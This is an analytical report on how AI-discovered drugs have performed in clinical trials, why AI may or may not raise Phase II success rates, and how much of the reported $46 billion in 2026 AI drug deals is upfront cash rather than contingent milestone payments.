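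Verge Genomics' VRG50635 was also ineffective, but it failed in a Phase Ib trial, so it would not lower any Phase II success rate. Verge used its AI platform to discover the drug as a treatment for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. To look for signs of benefit, researchers measured neurofilament light chain, a protein that damaged nerve cells release into the blood. They expected the level to fall, but it rose, and the drug missed the trial's main endpoint, according to IntuitionLabs. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists the drug among the field's high-profile setbacks.

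Verge has since moved away from developing its own drugs and now offers its AI platform to partners. If it had called its failed study Phase IIa, the result would have counted against the AI group's Phase II success rate. More companies now look for signs of benefit in Phase I, so Phase II success rates increasingly leave out drugs that failed for lack of benefit, which Phase II was meant to detect.

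### Earlier trials

Most other AI drugs with published results are in early cancer trials. These trials usually have no placebo group, and doctors report the response rate, the share of patients whose tumors shrink by a set amount.

Schrödinger reported in June 2025 that 22% of patients responded to SGR-1505, its drug for a type of lymphoma that had returned or resisted treatment. In October 2025, Iambic Therapeutics reported responses in 28% of patients with measurable tumors. Their cancers were driven by the protein HER2, and some had already tried the leading drugs for these cancers. Recursion's REC-617 shrank the tumor of one woman whose ovarian cancer had stopped responding to platinum chemotherapy. Advanced tumors rarely shrink without treatment, so these results suggest that the drugs are active. The results do not show that the drugs help patients live longer or are better than existing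 ones.

Relay Therapeutics designed RLY-2608 with software that models how proteins move. The company reported that half of the breast cancer patients taking the drug went at least 11 months before their disease worsened or they died. The trial had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of that time the drug added.

In August 2025, Schrödinger stopped developing another cancer drug, SGR-2921, after two patients died from the treatment in Phase I. Exscientia stopped an early trial of its cancer drug EXS21546 in October 2023 because it doubted that any dose would be both effective and safe enough.

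Companies have also given up promising drugs for business reasons. Absci designed ABS-101, an antibody for inflammatory bowel disease, to stay in the body for a long time. In early Phase I data, it lasted longer than older antibodies against the same target, but Absci decided not to pay for further trials and is looking for another company to take over the program. Until it finds one or gives up, analysts have to decide whether to treat the program as active or stopped.

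### Whether any AI-discovered drug has been approved

As of early December 2026, no regulator is known to have approved a drug whose target or molecule came from AI. AIAIAI.FYI, which last checked its list on November 18, found no full FDA approval. No authority had approved zasocitinib, the drug closest to approval, by the end of September, according to Campbell.

The worldwide claim is less certain than the American one. Regulators do not record whether developers used AI to discover a drug, and the private trackers, which concentrate on the FDA, could have missed a little-known drug approved elsewhere. That seems unlikely, because its developer would have a strong reason to publicize being first.

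The answer changes if repurposed drugs count. Early in 2020, scientists at BenevolentAI used the company's software to look for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19 and picked baricitinib, an arthritis pill from Eli Lilly. In later trials it reduced deaths among hospitalized patients, and the FDA approved it for them in 2022. AI succeeded here in matching a drug to a disease, but the molecule came from another drug company, Incyte, which had licensed it to Eli Lilly in 2009. Lists of AI-discovered drugs leave out baricitinib because AI did not discover the molecule, and a strict count would exclude REC-4881 for the same reason.

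Zasocitinib is the next likely candidate for approval. The FDA accepted Takeda's application in September 2026 and granted it priority review, which shortens the target for a decision from ten months after acceptance to six. The decision is due in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Approval is likely, because about nine in ten applications succeed in BIO's data and zasocitinib's trial results are strong. Those who consider zasocitinib an AI drug would then count it as the first to be approved.

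Rentosertib would have a less disputed claim to being the first approved AI drug, but approval is years away. According to AIAIAI.FYI, one of its lead investigators expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III if all goes well, or between late 2029 and late 2030. The main results are not due until about October 2029 and regulators need time to review them, so 2030 is more realistic.

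## Why AI might raise Phase II success, and why it might not

Results from a handful of drugs can't settle whether AI will raise success rates in general, but there is a plausible argument that it should:

1. Most drugs that fail in Phase II fail because they do not help patients enough.
2. Many of those drugs act on the wrong target, or their developers test them in the wrong patients.
3. AI can choose targets and patients better than existing methods can.
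4. AI should therefore raise the Phase II success rate.

### Why drugs fail

Drugs fail in Phase II most often because they don't benefit patients enough. This lack of efficacy accounted for 51% of Phase II failures in 2008–2010 and 66% of Phase III failures in 2007–2010, according to figures from Arrowsmith cited in the *Sources & Evidence* of Deep Phenotype, a publication of the AI drug company insitro. Deep Phenotype also cites Hwang and colleagues, who followed 640 drugs that entered late-stage trials between 1998 and 2008. Of the drugs that failed, 57% lacked efficacy, 17% were unsafe, and 22% failed for commercial or funding reasons.

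At the industry success rate of 29%, 71 of every 100 drugs fail in Phase II, just over half of them (about 36) for lack of efficacy. To raise the success rate to 45%, AI would have to turn 16 of those 36 failures into successes. A company that used AI only to avoid starting weak programs would have a harder task. It would have to screen out about 36 of the 71 failures without losing any successes. That would leave 64 programs, of which the 29 successes would be 45%.

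Records of individual trials seem to show a different pattern. *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov* covers 367 trials that university hospitals in Germany and California stopped early. Only 22% stopped for scientific reasons, such as signs that the treatment was not working, while 48% stopped because too few patients enrolled. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* attributes 12.7% of early stops to poor efficacy or safety.

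Fewer than 8% of trials stop early, and a company that can't enroll enough patients usually redesigns the trial and runs it again. Companies usually abandon a whole program because the drug doesn't work or isn't safe, although startups that can't afford a second trial are an exception.

### Wrong targets

A drug can fail to show efficacy because its target matters little to the disease, because it doesn't reach the right target in sufficient amounts at a tolerable dose, or because a badly designed trial fails to detect its effect. The studies that Deep Phenotype cites do not give the share of failures from each cause. If wrong targets caused half of the efficacy failures, AI would have to turn nearly nine in ten of them into successes to raise the Phase II rate from 29% to 45% through better targets alone.

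AstraZeneca's experience suggests that better choices can make a large difference. Its scientists reviewed the company's projects from 2005 to 2010 and found recurring weaknesses in the choice of target, the amount of drug reaching it, and the choice of patients. The company then imposed stricter rules on all three. The share of its drug candidates that got through Phase III rose from 4% to 19% in 2012–2016, and its scientists attributed most of the remaining failures to mistaken ideas about the disease. Deep Phenotype credits the stricter rules, not AI, for the improvement, but this is a before-and-after comparison at one company, so other changes may have contributed.

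Human genetics provides broader evidence. Some people are born with gene variants that make a protein more or less active. If they get a disease unusually often or rarely, the protein probably plays a part in causing it, and a drug that changes its activity has a better chance of working. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) estimated that programs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to go from human trials to approval as programs without it. The advantage grew with researchers' confidence that they had identified the right gene. For Mendelian evidence, which comes from diseases caused by a fault in a single gene, the ratio was 3.7.

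These ratios cover all of human testing, but much of the advantage seems to arise in Phase II. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that genetically supported drugs did better in Phases II and III. *Human genetics as a model for target validation* describes an earlier study in which the share of drug mechanisms with genetic support rose from 2% before human trials to 8.2% among approved drugs. The largest increase came between Phase II and Phase III, as one would expect if Phase II removes drugs with poorly chosen targets.

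A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the 2.6-fold advantage splits evenly between Phases II and III, so that genetic support multiplies the success rate in each by √2.6, or about 1.61. Suppose also that 5% of ordinary programs have genetic support. If u is the Phase II success rate without it:

0.95u + 0.05 × 1.61u = 0.29

The success rate works out to about 28% for programs without genetic support and about 45% for programs with it. A company could therefore match the AI-native figure just by working only on genetically supported targets. If half its targets had genetic support, its rate would be about 37%.

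The 2.6 ratio may overstate how much a company would gain by following genetics. Researchers often study the genetics of a target because a drug against it has worked, which makes genetic support look more predictive than it was when the program began. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* also notes that the early studies did not single out programs that started from genetic evidence. But King and colleagues found that Mendelian evidence also predicted later successes. In the earlier study, the ratio was still 1.8 when researchers used only genome-wide scans, which do not start from known drug targets.

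### Wrong patients

Choosing the wrong patients for a trial can hide a drug's benefit. Suppose a drug improves a symptom score by six points in one third of patients and does nothing for the rest. The average improvement is two points, and a trial needs about nine times as many patients to detect an effect one third as large. If doctors could identify the patients who respond and enroll only them, a small Phase II trial might succeed where a much larger one would have failed.

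There is less evidence on how often this happens. AstraZeneca's review named patient selection as a recurring problem but did not measure it separately. Deep Phenotype argues that developers usually enroll the wrong patients because they do not understand the disease well enough, so this failure would have much the same cause as choosing the wrong target.

### How companies use AI

In McKinsey's *'It will be a paradigm shift'*, Koller described one way to choose a target. Scientists at insitro use CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to put a disease-causing gene variant into cells. They study the living cells with a microscope that uses machine learning to detect differences in how the cells look and behave. They then search for changes that return the diseased cells to a healthier state, and assess these as possible new targets. In *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered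 Nodal Biology*, Greka (2026) wants models that can predict how human cells will respond to any disease-causing change, which would let researchers find targets with fewer experiments.

**Designing a molecule.** Chemists can use one kind of model to predict the target's three-dimensional shape and another to predict how a molecule will behave, including how tightly it binds, how well it dissolves, how fast the body clears it and whether it may be toxic. Bearably Light's *Is machine learning taking over drug discovery?* describes both kinds of model. Chemists then make and test the most promising molecules.

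This mostly improves safety, dosing and speed. The room for improvement has also shrunk. According to figures from Kola and Landis in Deep Phenotype, poor absorption and related problems caused about 40% of failures in 1991 but only about 10% by 2000, because companies had begun testing for them early.

A better molecule can still improve efficacy if earlier drugs acted too weakly on a good target, as suggested by zasocitinib, which outperformed a rival TYK2 drug. Sun and colleagues argue that some drugs fail on efficacy because too little of the drug reaches the diseased tissue. AI can do little about this so far because developers rarely measure drug levels in human tissue, so there is little data to train a model on.

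**Selecting patients.** Researchers can train a model on the genes, tissue samples or scans of patients whose response to treatment they already know. The model then scores new patients, and the trial enrolls only those above a set cutoff. But few patients with the disease have taken the drug before Phase II, so researchers must rely on laboratory results or data from patients who took similar drugs.

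Companies also use AI to find eligible patients faster. Slow recruitment is common. Of 114 British trials that recruited between 1994 and 2002, only 31% reached their original target. Faster recruitment saves time and money and may keep a trial from being too small, but it doesn't make the drug work better.

| Use of AI | What it can improve | Possible effect on Phase II success |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Whether the drug acts on a cause of the disease | Large |
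| Designing the molecule | Safety, dosing and speed | Small, unless earlier molecules acted too weakly on a good target |
| Selecting patients likely to respond | How clearly a benefit shows up | Large for drugs that help only some patients |
| Finding eligible patients faster | The length and cost of the trial | Small |

AI could therefore raise Phase I success without changing Phase II success. Suppose 30 of every 100 drugs entering human trials have a target that matters to the disease. If half of all drugs pass Phase I, 15 of the 50 entering Phase II have a relevant target. If better molecules raise the Phase I pass rate to 90%, 27 of the 90 entering Phase II do. The share is 30% in both cases, so the Phase II success rate stays the same even though 12 more drugs with a relevant target reach Phase II.

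The *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* paper that called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited" compared equal improvements in speed, cost and success across drug development, and found that better clinical success, especially around Phase II, had the greatest effect. Shaywitz, a coauthor of the paper, describes the analysis in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). Much AI work nevertheless focuses on finding molecules that bind a target, because data on binding are plentiful. Public databases hold more than a million such molecules, while only a few thousand drugs are on the market.

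### Poor models of disease

An AI system that learns from cells and animals can only be as good a guide to patients as those cells and animals are. Mice are a poor guide to Alzheimer's disease. They do not get it, partly because their version of amyloid-β, the protein that builds up in patients' brains, differs from the human one in three places. Researchers have made more than 100 genetically altered strains to imitate the disease. The two most widely used reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes seen in people, according to Yarbro and colleagues, whose work Deep Phenotype cites. Adding further human-like defects raises this to about 42%.

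Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, and colleagues use the term "predictive validity" for how closely a drug's score in a laboratory model tracks its usefulness in people. If the correlation is weak, screening more drugs mostly finds more drugs that do well in the model but fail in patients. Innovation Endeavors' *Metrics that matter*, a venture capital newsletter, reports the team's calculation that raising the correlation by 0.1 would help as much as testing 40 times as many compounds. The newsletter cautions that the exact numbers are probably wrong but the direction is right. In Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell argues that training AI on data from poor laboratory models only produces wrong answers faster.

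This objection is strongest for diseases that animals do not naturally get. It is weaker when a target has human genetic support, because that evidence comes from people.

### Missing data

AI could learn to predict protein structures from known structures across many species because proteins fold by much the same rules in all of them. It can't learn about human disease from other species in the same way. Deep Phenotype estimates that switching off each of the roughly 19,400 human protein-coding genes in a few hundred types of cell would take around 10 million experiments. Researchers have tested about 10,000 such changes in fewer than 100 settings, nearly all of them laboratory cell lines. The existing data can also be hard to combine, because two laboratories may get different results from what looks like the same experiment.

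Models need examples of bad targets as well as good ones, but developers often publish little about their failed trials. Ten percent of the stopped trials in the German and Californian hospitals had no recorded reason for stopping. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* calls for fuller recording of negative results. Even a complete record would be hard to learn from, because it's often unclear whether the target, the molecule, the dose or the choice of patients caused a trial to fail. A model could also learn to treat a good target as bad because its program ran out of money.

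Both problems make feedback slow. A chemist can find out within days whether a molecule binds its target, but a company may wait years to learn whether binding that target helps patients.

### More candidates for the same trials

In his 2017 LifeSciVC post *Four Decades Of Hacking Biotech And Yet Biology Still Consumes Everything*, Bruce Booth, a partner at the venture capital firm Atlas Venture, supported computational drug design and described several investments in it, though he observed that software had changed biotech very slowly. His October 2026 warning on the same blog about an abundance of candidates does not come from hostility to the technology.

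In Pearlman's summary of the newer argument, AI lets small teams design molecules that once required a large research department, but the models work best near known targets and chemical structures. Companies therefore produce many drugs for the same popular targets. Booth counts more than 100 programs worldwide against each of the top eight targets. Their developers will compete for safety laboratories, manufacturing capacity and trial patients, and many of the drugs will prove no better than existing treatments. Booth expects the problem to worsen for three to five years before it improves. Patients may still benefit if the best drug emerges from a crowded field.

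Other data also show companies crowding around the same targets. About a quarter of the 13,600 drug–target pairs in development in 2024 involved 37 targets, according to L.E.K. figures in Deep Phenotype. The number of new targets entering development fell from about 100 a year before the pandemic to 30 in 2024. Companies have always favored proven targets, so this doesn't show that AI caused the crowding.

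Booth's precedent is a 2001 report in which Lehman Brothers and McKinsey predicted that sequencing the human genome would flood the industry with untested targets and raise failure rates. The comparison is imperfect because the many new drugs Booth now expects are largely for proven targets, and such drugs are more likely to work in Phase II than drugs for untested ones. Crowding could raise the Phase II success rate while making each success less valuable. It could also lower the rate if companies drop effective drugs because a rival is ahead.

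Pearlman's own objection is more directly relevant to the success rate. A better molecule does not make the idea behind its target more likely to be right. Pearlman considers AI a very good source of ideas, but thinks knowledge of what works in patients has always been scarcer than ideas.

AI can't speed up the trials themselves very much either. Deep Phenotype estimates that it could remove 11% to 17% of the nine years between choosing a candidate and launching the drug. The estimate assumes that AI cuts 40% to 60% of the 26 months spent on tasks such as opening trial sites and cleaning data, and a little of the 12 months of laboratory and animal work. It assumes no change to the 54 months in which doctors treat patients and wait for results. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* also calls clinical development the main constraint, though Formation markets itself as the company that can fix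 it.

### Replies from AI developers

Koller accepts much of this criticism. insitro's *Introducing Deep Phenotype* summarizes her complaint that the industry builds "better keys" for the "wrong locks". She proposes using AI on the biology of disease as well as on molecules. She thinks this can be done without first mapping every state of every human cell, because a model of the biology relevant to one disease may be enough to find a target for it.

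Some of the missing data are also becoming available. In 2025 Xaira, an AI drug company, released measurements from about 8 million cells after reducing the activity of genes across the genome in two cell lines. Its 2026 collection covers 25.6 million cells in 16 settings, including stem cells. That is fast growth, but 16 settings is far fewer than the several hundred types of human cell. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners, a biotech investor, told Primack and Rychlewski that more data for models of biology, along with regulatory reform and eventually quantum computing, would let AI "fundamentally disrupt the industry".

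Koller also expects a better understanding of disease to yield biomarkers, measurements such as the level of a blood protein that show early whether a drug is working. These could help doctors choose patients and end hopeless trials sooner. Shaywitz, who once worked on them at Merck, warns that researchers need years of patient results to prove that a biomarker predicts a real benefit. A company that pays for this work also helps its competitors, so Shaywitz sees a role for public funders and disease foundations.

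Some leaders of AI companies are far more optimistic. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in April 2025 that AI might help end disease "within the next decade or so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in August 2026 that curing most human disease would be possible in about five to ten years. Pearlman (2026), in *Why are so many AI kingpins moving toward drug discovery?*, notes that the predicted date had come no closer in the 16 months between the two statements. Neither forecast is evidence about Phase II, and progress in mathematics or software doesn't remove the need to measure drugs' effects in patients.

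### The weakest premise

The weakest premise is that AI can choose targets and patients better than existing methods. The genetic evidence shows that the choice of target matters, but a company can look up a gene's links to disease without AI. To improve on this, AI has to find good targets that ordinary genetics misses or resolve cases where the genetics is unclear. Resolving unclear cases is promising because genetic support predicts success better when researchers are confident which gene is responsible.

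Drug companies mostly claim benefits from AI other than higher Phase II success. In BioSpace's September 2026 account, Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, expects AI to speed up research and raise productivity, and AstraZeneca's Pam Cheng points to shorter development times and automated manufacturing. Neither claims there that a larger share of drugs now works in patients.

The trial record barely tests whether AI can choose better targets. The AI programs in IQVIA's data used AI more often to design molecules than to find targets, so their lack of a Phase II advantage is weak evidence about target choice, as a high success rate would have been. A more direct test would have AI systems rank the targets of drugs entering Phase II and publish the rankings before any results appeared. If drugs with highly ranked targets then succeeded more often than their genetic support alone predicted,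 the rankings would have added information beyond the genetic evidence.

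## What the $46 billion in deals is made of

Drug companies and investors are committing large sums to AI before that kind of evidence exists. Most of the $46 billion in investment and licensing deals reported for the first half of 2026 is probably money they will pay only if drugs succeed.

It is unknown who calculated the $46 billion, which deals it covers, and whether it includes acquisitions or sales of shares on the stock market. Other figures for the same six months narrow the possibilities.

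### Why much of the money has not changed hands

J.P. Morgan's *Q2 2026 Biopharma Licensing and Venture Report* (2026) puts venture funding for all drug companies in the first half at $16.3 billion and the headline value of research licensing deals at $166.7 billion. Buyers paid 6% of that headline value upfront, or about $10 billion. Drug companies raised another $5 billion by listing on US stock exchanges. Isomorphic, the AI drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, raised $2.1 billion that J.P. Morgan seems to have left out. The cash from all these sources comes to about $33 billion, well short of $46 billion even if all of it had gone to AI companies.

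The rest must be acquisitions or milestone payments that no buyer owes yet. Milestones are more likely, since the total covers "investment and licensing deals".

AI companies received 19.2% of the 26.75 billion in private funding that developers of new drugs raised worldwide in the first half of 2026, 中财网 reported in August. The article gives the total in yuan but almost certainly means dollars, because in yuan the AI share would be about $0.7 billion, a third of Isomorphic's round alone. In dollars, the share is about $5.1 billion.

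That would leave about $41 billion of the $46 billion. If all of it were licensing, with the industry's usual 6% paid upfront, buyers would have paid about $2.5 billion at signing. Investors and buyers together would then have paid about $7.6 billion, or a sixth of the total. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different sources and assumes that the $46 billion includes no acquisitions.

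A few large deals could account for most of the $46 billion. The table lists some of the biggest, with figures from IQVIA's review *Biopharma M&A* (Gores and House, 2026), *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* (Dogum, 2026), BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'AI drug discovery'* (2026), 中财网, and the announcements discussed below.

| Deal | Date in 2026 | Headline value | Paid at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
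| AstraZeneca and CSPC | First half | $18.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Lilly and Insilico | March | $2.75 billion | $115 million |
| Sanofi and Earendil | January | $2.56 billion | Unknown |
| SK Biopharmaceuticals and Insilico | June | Over $2.5 billion | Unknown |
| Isomorphic's funding round | May | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Deerfield and METiS | By early July | $1.6 billion | Unknown |

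These six add up to about $30 billion. Insilico had signed ten deals worth nearly $10 billion by the end of July, according to 中财网. Its other eight would add almost $5 billion, bringing the sum to about $35 billion, or three quarters of the total, although some of the eight may date from July.

The largest item, AstraZeneca's deal with the Chinese company CSPC for eight obesity and diabetes programs, is also the most doubtful as an AI deal. The *South China Morning Post* tagged both companies in *China AI drug-design deals swell as US scrutiny mounts* (Zhang, 2026). But Gores and House use the deal as an example of Chinese licensing generally, and they leave AI partnerships out of their total for that category. If the deal is counted as an AI deal, it makes up 40% of the $46 billion.

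### How a licensing deal pays out

In a licensing deal, a drug company buys the right to develop and sell another company's drugs without buying the company itself. It makes an upfront payment, which is normally nonrefundable, and further payments if the drugs reach agreed milestones. These milestones range from the first human trial to annual sales above a set level, and the largest payments usually come last.

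The buyer often also owes royalties, a percentage of the drug's sales. Headline values normally leave these out because nobody knows how much a drug will sell. If the buyer loses interest, it can usually return the rights and owe no further milestones.

In March 2026 Lilly agreed to pay Insilico up to $2.75 billion for exclusive rights to several undisclosed drugs not yet tested in people. *Big Pharma Bets Big on AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports a first payment of $115 million, which is about 4% of the maximum. The other $2.635 billion is in milestone payments.

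Isomorphic received an even smaller share upfront in its first two deals, with Lilly and Novartis in January 2024. The upfront payments were $82.5 million out of nearly $3 billion, or a little under 3%.

Upfront payments that make up such a small share of a deal are also common outside AI. Bristol Myers Squibb paid the Chinese company Hengrui $600 million upfront in a $15.2 billion deal, or about 4%, and Pfizer paid Innovent $650 million upfront in a $10.5 billion deal, or about 6%. Both deals cover at least a dozen programs.

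Headline values have also grown much faster than upfront payments. In J.P. Morgan's data, the total value of licensing deals rose from $124.1 billion in 2019 to $271.5 billion in 2025, but the share paid upfront fell from 13% to 7%. The upfront cash going to the companies selling the drugs therefore rose by less than a fifth, from about $16 billion to $19 billion.

Upfront payments are a better guide to how much buyers think a drug is worth, because buyers lose that money if the drug fails. The table gives median upfront payments by large drug companies in the first half of 2026, according to J.P. Morgan. Some medians are based on only a few deals.

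| Stage of the most advanced drug at signing | Median upfront payment |
|---|---|
| Technology platform or early discovery | $62 million |
| Preclinical | $40 million |
| Phase I | $180 million |
| Phase II | $363 million |
| Phase III | $700 million |

Buyers pay far more for a drug that has been tested in people. Platform deals probably cost more than preclinical ones because they often cover several projects. Lilly paid $115 million for Insilico's drugs, nearly three times the preclinical median, but the deal covered more than one drug. That was much less than large companies typically pay for a single program in Phase II.

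### What a billion dollars of milestones is worth

The expected value of a milestone is the payment multiplied by the chance that it falls due. Companies rarely publish their payment schedules, so this example uses a fictional deal with $50 million upfront and $1 billion in milestones for one preclinical drug. Both figures are close to J.P. Morgan's medians for large companies' early cancer deals.

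The calculation assumes the drug has a 60% chance of reaching human trials and then succeeds at BIO's average rates. It also assumes 30% of approved drugs sell well enough to trigger the sales milestones. The last column reduces each payment by 10% a year, compounded, because money received later is worth less.

| Event | Payment | Chance | Expected payment | Year | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
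| Phase I starts | $10 million | 60% | $6.0 million | 2 | $5.0 million |
| Phase II starts | $20 million | 31% | $6.2 million | 4 | $4.3 million |
| Phase III starts | $50 million | 9.0% | $4.5 million | 6 | $2.5 million |
| Approval | $120 million | 4.7% | $5.7 million | 10 | $2.2 million |
| Sales targets | $800 million | 1.4% | $11.3 million | 14 | $3.0 million |
| Total | $1 billion | | $34 million | | $17 million |

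On these assumptions, the $1 billion of milestones is worth about $34 million on average, or $17 million after allowing for the delay. The $50 million upfront payment is worth more than the milestones, although it makes up less than 5% of the headline value.

The result depends heavily on the payment schedule. The milestones would be worth more if the seller negotiated larger payments at the start of Phase I and smaller ones for sales. Raising the Phase II success rate from 29% to 45% would also increase the expected milestone payments by about a third, from $34 million to $46 million, before any allowance for delay. But $46 million is still only 4.6% of the milestones' face value.

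If the same 3.4% applied to Lilly's $2.635 billion of possible milestone payments, Insilico could expect about $89 million from them. With the upfront payment, the deal would be worth about $204 million, or 7% of its headline value. Lilly and Insilico know which drugs are involved and how the payments are divided, so their own estimates may be very different.

Deals for several drugs are especially unlikely to pay in full, because every drug has to reach every milestone. If a deal covers five drugs like the one in the table, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that regulators approve all five is about one in four million. The seller could still earn hundreds of millions of dollars from one successful drug.

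A better estimate would start from the milestones that buyers have paid, but there is no known count of these for AI deals. Companies often announce a deal's maximum value at signing and report any later payments in their accounts. XtalPi, a Chinese company that combines AI with robotic laboratories, has received a second payment of $19 million from a platform partner, according to 中财网, but it is unclear whether the payment was for reaching a research goal or was simply an installment.

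Ilancheran and Rao (2026), in *The 2026 Pharma R&D AI Sourcing Map*, agree that most of the headline value in this year's AI deals depends on future milestones. They treat the largest deals for computing power separately. These commit a drug company to several years of infrastructure, whatever happens to a particular drug. If the $46 billion includes such contracts, more of it may eventually be paid, though that money would go to technology companies.

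### Why totals from different databases do not fit together

The share of the drug business that AI appears to have taken over depends on which industry total the $46 billion is divided by. *Biopharma shatters quarterly deal record with $90.4B Q2 haul* (Lanier, 2026) puts the value of drug industry deals in the first half of 2026 at $170.11 billion, up 22% from a year earlier. AI would account for 27% of that total. If the total were J.P. Morgan's figure of $16.3 billion for venture funding, AI would account for 282%, which is impossible for a share.

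The second calculation fails because the $46 billion includes licensing and the $16.3 billion does not. The first has a less obvious version of the same problem. Lanier's total of $170.11 billion is close to J.P. Morgan's $166.7 billion for licensing alone. Adding acquisitions would bring J.P. Morgan's total to about $263 billion, so Lanier's probably leaves them out. It may also leave out venture rounds, in which case Isomorphic's $2.1 billion could be in the $46 billion but not in the $170.11 billion.

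Even totals with similar names can differ widely. *A Quarterly Report on Financing Trends* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, covers US life sciences, which includes companies that do not develop drugs.

| First half of 2026 | What the source counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Venture, J.P. Morgan | Drug companies worldwide | $16.3 billion in 235 rounds |
| Venture, Orrick | US life sciences companies | $14.9 billion in 633 deals |
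| Private funding, 中财网 | Developers of new drugs worldwide | $26.75 billion, if in dollars |
| Acquisitions, J.P. Morgan | Upfront payments only, deals of any size | $96 billion in 80 deals |
| Acquisitions, Gores and House | Majority stakes in deals of at least $250 million | $130 billion in 42 deals |

Gores and House count about half as many acquisitions as J.P. Morgan, but the total value they report is a third higher. They exclude deals below a minimum size, which removes many acquisitions but little money. J.P. Morgan leaves out payments that depend on later events, which probably explains much of the difference in value.

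Venture funding totals depend on whether they include the $2.1 billion that Isomorphic raised in May. Isomorphic is based in London, but J.P. Morgan reports less than that amount for both the United Kingdom in the first half ($1.1 billion) and all of Europe in the second quarter ($1.5 billion). Its analysts must have left the round out or assigned it to another region. They probably left it out, because they list a $435 million round among the half-year's largest without mentioning Isomorphic. The drug industry news site BioPharma Dive includes the round and warns that it has partly inflated the site's own count of venture funding.

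Sources also differ on the number of stock market listings. J.P. Morgan counted 13 in the first half, while BioSpace's *5 largest VC rounds of H1 2026* gives 18 since the start of the year. J.P. Morgan leaves out listings of $15 million or less and those outside the two main US exchanges, which may account for the other five.

A fair estimate of AI's share of drug deals would use one database, one date range and one definition of AI, and would report upfront cash separately from milestone payments. The $46 billion could be used in such an estimate if its publisher also counted non-AI deals by the same rules, but no such figure has turned up.

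### A few companies receive much of the investment

Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced its $2.1 billion round on May 12. Thrive Capital led the round, and the other investors included Alphabet and two of its funds, GV and CapitalG. The round equals about 40% of the $5.1 billion that AI drug companies appear to have raised privately in the first half of the year. Part of that total therefore came from Alphabet funding a company it had founded.

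On November 17, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a separate $5 billion round, led by Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital. This round came too late to be part of the $46 billion. Isomorphic's two rounds in 2026 total $7.1 billion, though some accounts count only the $5 billion from November. By comparison, venture investors put $3.2 billion into all AI drug development in the 12 months before PitchBook's November 2025 report, according to Fierce Biotech.

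Isomorphic had not disclosed any drug candidates when it raised the first of these sums (BioSpace, *AI-fueled Isomorphic bags $2.1B, the second largest biotech round ever*). In November its drugs were still in preclinical research. Its investors were paying for software, staff and the prospect of future drugs.

Very large rounds are common among AI companies generally. BioCentury's *AI biotechs punched above their weight in 1H26 venture megarounds* (2026) found that seven AI biotechs and seven other biotechs raised at least $200 million each in the first half of the year, although AI companies made up less than a quarter of the financings. An AI company was therefore about three times as likely to raise that much.

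BioCentury's median round was smaller for AI biotechs than for others, so a few very large rounds account for the group's advantage. PitchBook found a higher median for AI-native biotechs over the previous five years, at $21.8 million compared with $13.7 million for drug companies generally, according to Fierce Biotech. The market may have changed, or the two sources may be counting different kinds of companies. BioCentury includes any biotech that describes AI or a related method as a core part of its strategy, which is a looser test than building the company around AI.

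Investors have continued to favor large rounds since June. Enveda, which looks for drugs in natural chemicals, raised $311 million in September. Pathos AI, a cancer drug company, raised $237 million in October in a round led by Bristol Myers Squibb. Some rounds have been smaller, such as the $25 million PsiThera raised in November for its immune disease drugs.

The deals are also concentrated among a few buyers. Ilancheran and Rao examined 50 AI deals that drug companies announced between January 1 and October 14, 2026. Most of the 30 largest drug companies had signed one or two, while seven had signed three or more. Lilly, one of the seven, has also licensed drugs from Insilico, worked with Isomorphic, and bought shares in Insilico's December 2025 stock market listing, which raised about $293 million. A large part of the apparent demand for AI drugs may therefore reflect the judgment of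 a few companies.

### What the spending says about the drugs

The deals are evidence of what informed buyers expect. Before a drug company signs, its scientists can usually examine the seller's unpublished laboratory results and may also test the molecules themselves. A buyer that pays $115 million after such a review probably believes that at least some of the drugs are promising.

Repeat deals are stronger evidence, because the buyer already knows how the partner works. Novartis doubled its programs with Isomorphic to six in February 2025, about a year after their first agreement and on the same financial terms, according to *AI can now design drugs in seconds*, a post on Dubach's personal blog. Lilly's March 2026 deal with Insilico was their third, after a software license in 2023 and a $100 million research collaboration in November 2025. Sanofi has also signed a second large deal with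 Earendil.

So far, these buyers have learned mostly about discovery. About 64% of the deals in Ilancheran and Rao's sample are for discovery and finding targets, compared with 24% for clinical development. Within a year or two, a partner can show that its software produces molecules that bind a difficult target and dissolve well, but not that the molecules help patients.

Drug companies also have reasons to buy that have little to do with AI. Patents on several of their bestselling medicines will soon expire, and they need new products to replace the lost sales. Zhang cites this as a reason for their interest in Chinese AI companies, and Gores and House cite it as a reason for acquisitions across the industry. Chinese biotechs can also develop early drugs quickly and cheaply. A company that signs 12 licensing deals in six months, as Lilly did, can expect most of the drugs to fail and still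 make a profit if one succeeds.

Venture investors can also make money without a successful drug, by selling their shares after a stock market listing or to a larger company, years before any Phase III result. In April 2026 Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a young AI biotech, reportedly for about $400 million in stock, according to Dogum. Zercher, a PitchBook analyst quoted by BioSpace, said of Isomorphic's May financing that "rounds like these give tech capital a place to go in biotech". Zercher thought it was probably healthy that the rest of the industry was focusing on getting drugs to patients.

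Company profits need the same caution. A drug developer with nothing on sale can report a half-year profit because of one large upfront payment. Such a profit is evidence that a buyer wanted the drugs, but Lilly would have paid Insilico the same $115 million whether the drugs later worked or failed.

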